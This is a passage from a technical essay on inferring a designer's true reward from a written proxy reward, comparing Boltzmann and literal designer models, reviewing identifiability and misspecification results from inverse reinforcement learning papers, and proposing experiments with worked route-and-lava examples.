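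A more accurate model of the teachers didn't solve the problem. A half-and-half mixture of the two models predicted their actions far better than either alone, yet it did not improve the robot's inferences. Milli and Dragan show that a model can even predict behaviour better and infer its causes worse. In their example of nine observations, one model gives the data four times the probability that another does, but gives the true causes a joint probability of only 0.125, compared with 0.148. (The paper prints an expression worth 0.099 for the second figure, which would undo the example, but it contains one factor of 2/3 too many.)

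### Does the warning apply to written rewards?

None of these studies uses reward functions written by people to compare the two assumptions. The route example shows what could happen if the three true rewards are equally likely and the robot enters the second world after reading the proxy. The table gives the robot's average regret in that world.

| Who wrote the proxy | Observer assumes a Boltzmann designer | Observer assumes a descriptive designer |
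|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann designer (training world, β = 1) | 0.83 | 1.75 |
| Descriptive designer, right 80% of the time | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The loss increases by 0.92 if we wrongly assume that the designer was describing her wishes, and by 0.33 if we wrongly assume that she wasn't. Milli and Dragan warn about this asymmetry, but it depends on how bad lava is. If GL subtracted 6 per lava cell instead of 10, the increases would be 0.26 and 0.47, and wrongly assuming that she was describing her wishes would be the smaller mistake.

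Their proof doesn't cover this case either, because it requires the informative person to do at least as well as the other one when the robot assumes she isn't teaching. Here she does worse (1.00 against 0.83). An observer who assumes a Boltzmann designer treats G and GL as the same evidence, so a designer gains nothing by telling him about lava. A pedagogic designer in Milli and Dragan's sense would realise this and write either one. If she chose each proxy in proportion to the probability he would then assign to her true reward, the posterior of GL after G would be 0.46. Omitting lava is informative only if she expects someone to read the terms literally.

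The closest experimental test is a simulation in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*. When the speaker considered only the visible patch but the listener assumed she had a longer horizon, he read too much into her message and did worse than a listener who took it at face value. A listener who inferred her horizon avoided this mistake. So the danger of overestimating a speaker's helpfulness extends from demonstrations to language, at least with simulated speakers.

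The results with human guides are more favourable. Even the listeners who assumed a fixed horizon did better on average than the one who took messages at face value. This doesn't directly conflict with Milli and Dragan's result, because their literal robot infers why the speaker chose her words and the face-value listener doesn't. Sumers and colleagues also report that most of the improvement came from interpreting instructions. For descriptions, which are closer to reward weights, looking beyond the stated value helped much less. That supports taking the penalties a designer writes down at face value, but it is little evidence about the ones she leaves out. Each guide could mention only one feature at a time, so nobody would have taken her silence about the others as a sign that they didn't matter.

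## How to tell which designer model is right

A designer model can predict thousands of proxies better than any other model and still be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any behaviour that fits one combination of goals and a way of choosing also fits others, including some with the opposite goals.

### Goals and ways of choosing

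Their argument concerns a person whom an observer watches acting. They describe her as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy, π = p(R). Even if he already knows it completely, at least three odd pairs fit it:

- a planner that follows π whatever the reward, paired with a reward of zero everywhere
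- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, paired with the negative of that reward.

The first planner fits the designer's behaviour equally well when paired with any other reward function, so her behaviour rules out none of them. Whatever the robot does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible regret.

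The usual remedy for this kind of ambiguity is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the pair. Running p on R gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three odd pairs add only a few lines to the policy, so they are about as simple as a pair can be. Adding only two minus signs to any sensible pair also gives its mirror image, in which the person has the opposite goals and always works against them.

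These results assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any pair short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the odd ones, because it has to specify exactly how each bias works. They support this only with informal arguments, but the mirror image is a problem even if the conjecture is false.

### The same problem with one proxy

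The argument also applies to designers, because it needs only a rule that turns goals into something observable. Here the proxy replaces the policy, and the designer model replaces the planner. If the engineer writes G, she may be someone who writes G no matter what she wants, or a literal designer who wants G. The second explanation is very short, so a preference for simplicity could favour it and lead the robot to cross the lava.

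Two opposite Boltzmann designers can also behave identically. The Boltzmann formula depends only on β multiplied by the score, so a designer with β = −1 who wants the negative of GL writes every proxy with the same probability as one with β = 1 who wants GL. This holds for any menu and any anticipated situations. Suppose the observer gives β = −1 a probability of 10% and β = 1 a probability of 90%, and considers each true reward as likely as its negative. After a thousand proxies, he will still give β = −1 a probability of 10%.

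Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions that break such ties "normative assumptions", because observation alone cannot supply them. For a designer, four are useful:

- She does better than chance by her own standards, which rules out the mirror image.
- Her true reward belongs to a limited set. In the route example, no candidate favours lava.
- She chooses in the same way across similar tasks.
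- The observer knows her true reward in some of those tasks.

The first two assumptions are consistent with both the literal designer and the Boltzmann designer. The last two let the observer measure how the designer chooses proxy rewards in cases where he knows what she wants, then apply the result to cases where he doesn't.

### How wrong can the model be?

Any measured model will still be somewhat wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which errors are harmless. In their setting, a person with true reward R* behaves according to g(R*), but an observer assumes a different model, f. The observer looks for a reward R_h that satisfies f(R_h) = g(R*), and Skalse and Abate check whether R_h ranks policies in the same order as R*.

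| Assumed model | Does he recover the best policies? | Does he recover the full ranking of policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Yes, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only if nothing but β is wrong |
| Optimal | Only if the model is exactly right | No, even if the model is right |

They also show that the standard models guarantee that an observer will recover the best policies only if the observer has the discount factor and the environment's response to actions exactly right.

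Their theorem on β assumes that the observer knows exactly how often the person makes each choice, so it doesn't conflict with the route example, where assuming β = 1 instead of 0.1 sent the robot across the lava. An engineer who wants S and has β = 0.1 would write S for the training world 38% of the time. An observer who assumes β = 1 could match that frequency with a reward that subtracts 0.1 per step, which ranks all routes in the same order as S. An observer who sees only one proxy has no frequency to match, so a wrong β can mislead him.

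Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error in an inferred reward on a scale from 0, if it ranks policies the same way as the true reward, to 1, if it ranks them in reverse. For any error in the discount factor, however small, there is a true reward for which the inferred reward is off by about 0.5. Under any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, a tiny change in the person's behaviour can move the inferred reward by almost 1.

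This can happen when preferences are weak. If an engineer's true reward is G with all its weights divided by 1,000, then at β = 1 she writes G for the training world with probability 0.3338. If she has exactly the opposite preferences, the probability is 0.3329. An observer whose model is off by a thousandth can therefore get her preferences backwards. These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate note that limiting the candidate rewards may remove some of them. The candidates in the route example include no such weak rewards.

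### How large the errors usually are

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, though they too begin with a worst case. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes, but whose reward the observer gets badly wrong. Under certain true rewards, this person is far more likely to choose actions in a tiny interval around the ones the observer happened to see. The interval is so small that the person's overall behaviour hardly changes, but it contains all of the observer's data.

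Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, and prove a bound for better-behaved ones. If θ* is the list of true reward weights and θ̃ the inferred list, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, and it is zero when they match. The constant c comes from assuming strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each choice's probability curves downwards by at least c as the reward weights change in any direction. Under this assumption, a better model of the person gives a tighter limit on the error in the inferred reward.

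Their experiments agree with the bound. In gridworlds, simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping or were short-sighted, and the error in the inferred reward grew with the error in the model of the person. Hong and colleagues also collected demonstrations from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and trained a policy to imitate them. They mixed this policy with a near-optimal one to create models of varying accuracy. The closer the mixture was to the human policy, the more accurate the inferred location of the pad was.

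That test is easier than most real modelling problems because the unknown reward was a single number and each new mixture moved directly towards the right answer. In practice, a researcher who corrects one bias may leave another that used to offset it. Skalse and Abate also object to the theory, because the squared distance between two rewards can be tiny even if they rank policies in opposite ways, and because the proof assumes that only one reward fits the data best. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that log-concavity fails even in a simple navigation example.

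### From demonstrations to written rewards

The theorems about standard behavioural models and the bound on errors all concern demonstrations. The definitions in Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper also cover models that turn rewards into any other kind of data, including proxies. Those definitions require a model to work when it is correct, so two true rewards that produce the same data must be equivalent for the purpose at hand. The model of a Boltzmann designer who considers only the training world fails this requirement. She is equally likely to write any given proxy whether she wants G or GL, yet those rewards favour different routes in the second world. Even with endless proxies and a perfect model of this designer, an observer therefore has no guarantee of finding the right true reward.

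The bound from Hong and colleagues also fails for the lava weight. No route in the training world crosses lava, so changing this weight doesn't change the probability of any proxy. The log probability is flat in that direction, so c is zero and the bound is infinite. The bound may still be useful for the grass weight, which does affect the designer's choice.

With a single proxy, errors about rare choices can matter most. Suppose the observer is initially 90% sure that the engineer wants lava avoided (GL), with the rest split evenly between S and G. The engineer has both worlds in mind and writes G. Under the Boltzmann model at β = 1, an engineer who wants GL has only a 0.03% chance of writing G, so the posterior probability of GL drops to 0.6% and the robot crosses the lava. If such engineers actually write G 5% of the time, the posterior should be 48% and the robot should take the detour,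 so an error of about five percentage points in one probability changes the route.

Other problems with demonstrations may not affect written rewards. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies people whose preferences change as a reward gets closer. In its example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step after that are worth 30, but a reward t steps away counts for only 1/(1 + t) of its value. Before the person joins, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she may go home. The paper proves that such behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy. Someone who writes a reward function in advance isn't yet facing the exercise,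 so her proxy may avoid this reversal. This is a reason to expect different errors in proxies and demonstrations, and not to use a model fitted to one for the other.

### Learning the biases from data

Assuming the wrong bias can make the inferred reward less accurate. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and inferred their rewards. When the robot knew a person's bias, its accuracy depended on which bias it was, but wrongly assuming the person was Boltzmann-rational reduced accuracy by much more than those differences. In one gridworld, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because she can't see a much larger one further away. A robot that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the two rewards are similar.

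Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner instead of assuming one. They trained a neural network to predict a person's policy from an environment and a reward, then searched for the reward that best explained the person's behaviour. One version first learned the planner from tasks with known rewards. The other learned the planner and the rewards together, starting from a network that imitated an optimal planner. They tested both on 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator in 14-by-14 gridworlds. The table gives the true reward earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

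| Planner used for the inference | Average over all 12 | Optimal demonstrator | Boltzmann demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann choice | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Network that learns from known rewards first | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Network that learns both together, with the near-optimal start | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
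| Network that learns both together, without that start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimality | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that using a network instead of an exact planner loses far more than learning the bias gains, but their figures support a milder conclusion. Learning the bias from known rewards gained about 10 points on average over assuming Boltzmann choice, while the network scored about 11 points lower than the exact planner when the demonstrator was optimal. With a Boltzmann demonstrator, the exact planner failed almost completely.

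The network without the near-optimal start shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. It predicted an optimal demonstrator's actions in new gridworlds better than the version with that start (72.4% against 63.6%), but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. A designer model that predicts proxies well could also infer almost useless rewards.

The method would be hard to apply directly to designers. Each run used 8,000 policies from simulated demonstrators, and the version with known rewards used 7,000 of them to learn the planner. Shah and colleagues also assume that a person has the same bias in every task, which they call a strong assumption. A designer usually writes one proxy, so an observer would have to pool proxies from many people and also assume that those people share the same biases.

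### What the existing tests can show

Many tests of reward inference, including those by Mindermann and colleagues and by He and Dragan, use simulated designers who choose as the inference assumes. Such tests cannot show that the designer model is wrong. If simulated engineers get their true rewards from the observer's prior and write proxies by his formula, then 45% of the engineers to whom he assigns a 45% chance of wanting lava avoided will want it avoided. Bayes' rule guarantees this for any formula, even one that describes real engineers badly. These tests can still check whether an approximate normaliser is accurate enough, or whether a method picks useful questions.

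The simulations by Hong and colleagues and Shah and colleagues avoid this circularity, because most of their demonstrators have biases that the assumed model leaves out. But the researchers invented those biases too. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that demonstrations from real people differ detectably from ones simulated with the standard models.

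The experiments with human designers don't show how often people with a given aim of their own write each proxy, because the designers' aims were either assigned or unknown. Ratner and colleagues' participants tried to reproduce a route or arm movement they were shown, and Booth and colleagues' experts received a task with its own score. In He and Dragan's study, nobody knew the experts' true rewards.

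### Data that would separate the models

An experimenter could give several designers the same goal and count which proxies they write. To teach the goal without listing its weights, the experimenter could have them compare pairs of routes, with feedback, until they rank new routes correctly, including routes across lava. The designers would then write a reward for the training world, where the lava penalty is an idle term because it has no effect on the robot. The table gives the percentage of designers expected to write S, G and GL under each model, using the numbers from earlier examples.

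| Designer (training world only) | Goal GL: writes S, G, GL | Goal S: writes S, G, GL |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0, 0, 100 | 100, 0, 0 |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 1, 50, 50 | 79, 11, 11 |
| Satisficer who accepts a loss of up to 3 | 0, 50, 50 | 33, 33, 33 |
| Best of three random attempts | 4, 48, 48 | 70, 15, 15 |
| Starts with S and adds terms mainly after failures | 0, 80, 20 | 100, 0, 0 |
| Describes her goal, right 80% of the time | 10, 10, 80 | 80, 10, 10 |

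Experimenters can use idle terms to tell some of these models apart with few participants. If 20 engineers have the goal GL, and 16 write G while 4 write GL, the result favours the designer who adds terms after failures over the Boltzmann designer by about 57 to 1. This comparison is fair only if the experimenter fixes the 20% and the value of β beforehand. Fitting them to the same 20 engineers would make almost any result seem to support some model.

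The Boltzmann designer, the satisficer and the best-of-three designer are very hard to tell apart with the goal GL, because each includes the lava penalty about half the time. The goal S distinguishes the satisficer from the other two. To tell those two apart, the experimenter can lengthen the dirt route from 6 steps to 9, which makes mistakes worse. The Boltzmann designer should then write S 99% of the time, while the best-of-three designer should still write it only 70% of the time.

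Records of which environments designers tested in would show whether they judge proxies by behaviour. Suppose half the engineers with the goal GL see only the training world and the other half see both worlds. If they are Boltzmann designers, 50% of the first group and 0.03% of the second should write G, whereas if they are describers, 10% of both groups should. The same method can show how designers combine environments. With nine copies of the training world and one lava world, a Boltzmann designer who adds up the rewards writes G 0.03% of the time, while one who averages them writes it 31% of the time. The records also need to list the terms that each designer's tools allowed.

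Revision logs can show what the final proxies can't, such as whether designers keep revising after the robot behaves as they want. A satisficer would stop at that point. The log should also record why a designer made each change. A lava penalty is an idle term if she added it after an unrelated failure, but not if she added it after watching a simulated robot burn. This evidence is useful only if the experimenter doesn't require a minimum number of attempts, as Booth and colleagues did.

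Finally, an experimenter can study people with their own aims by showing them the two routes in the second world after they have written their proxies and asking which they prefer. If the three true rewards are equally common, the Boltzmann model predicts that 45% of the people who wrote G for the training world will choose the detour, while the descriptive model predicts only 10%. Asking a separate group who haven't written a proxy would show how common a preference for the detour is to begin with. This test still needs the normative assumption that people choose the route they prefer when they can see both, but that is easier to accept than an assumption about how they write reward functions.

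Programs that write rewards are easier to test than people. An experimenter can run a program hundreds of times on the same task description and score, and count how often it writes each proxy. That would show how the program turns a description and a score into a reward, but not how a person turns her aims into the description and the score.
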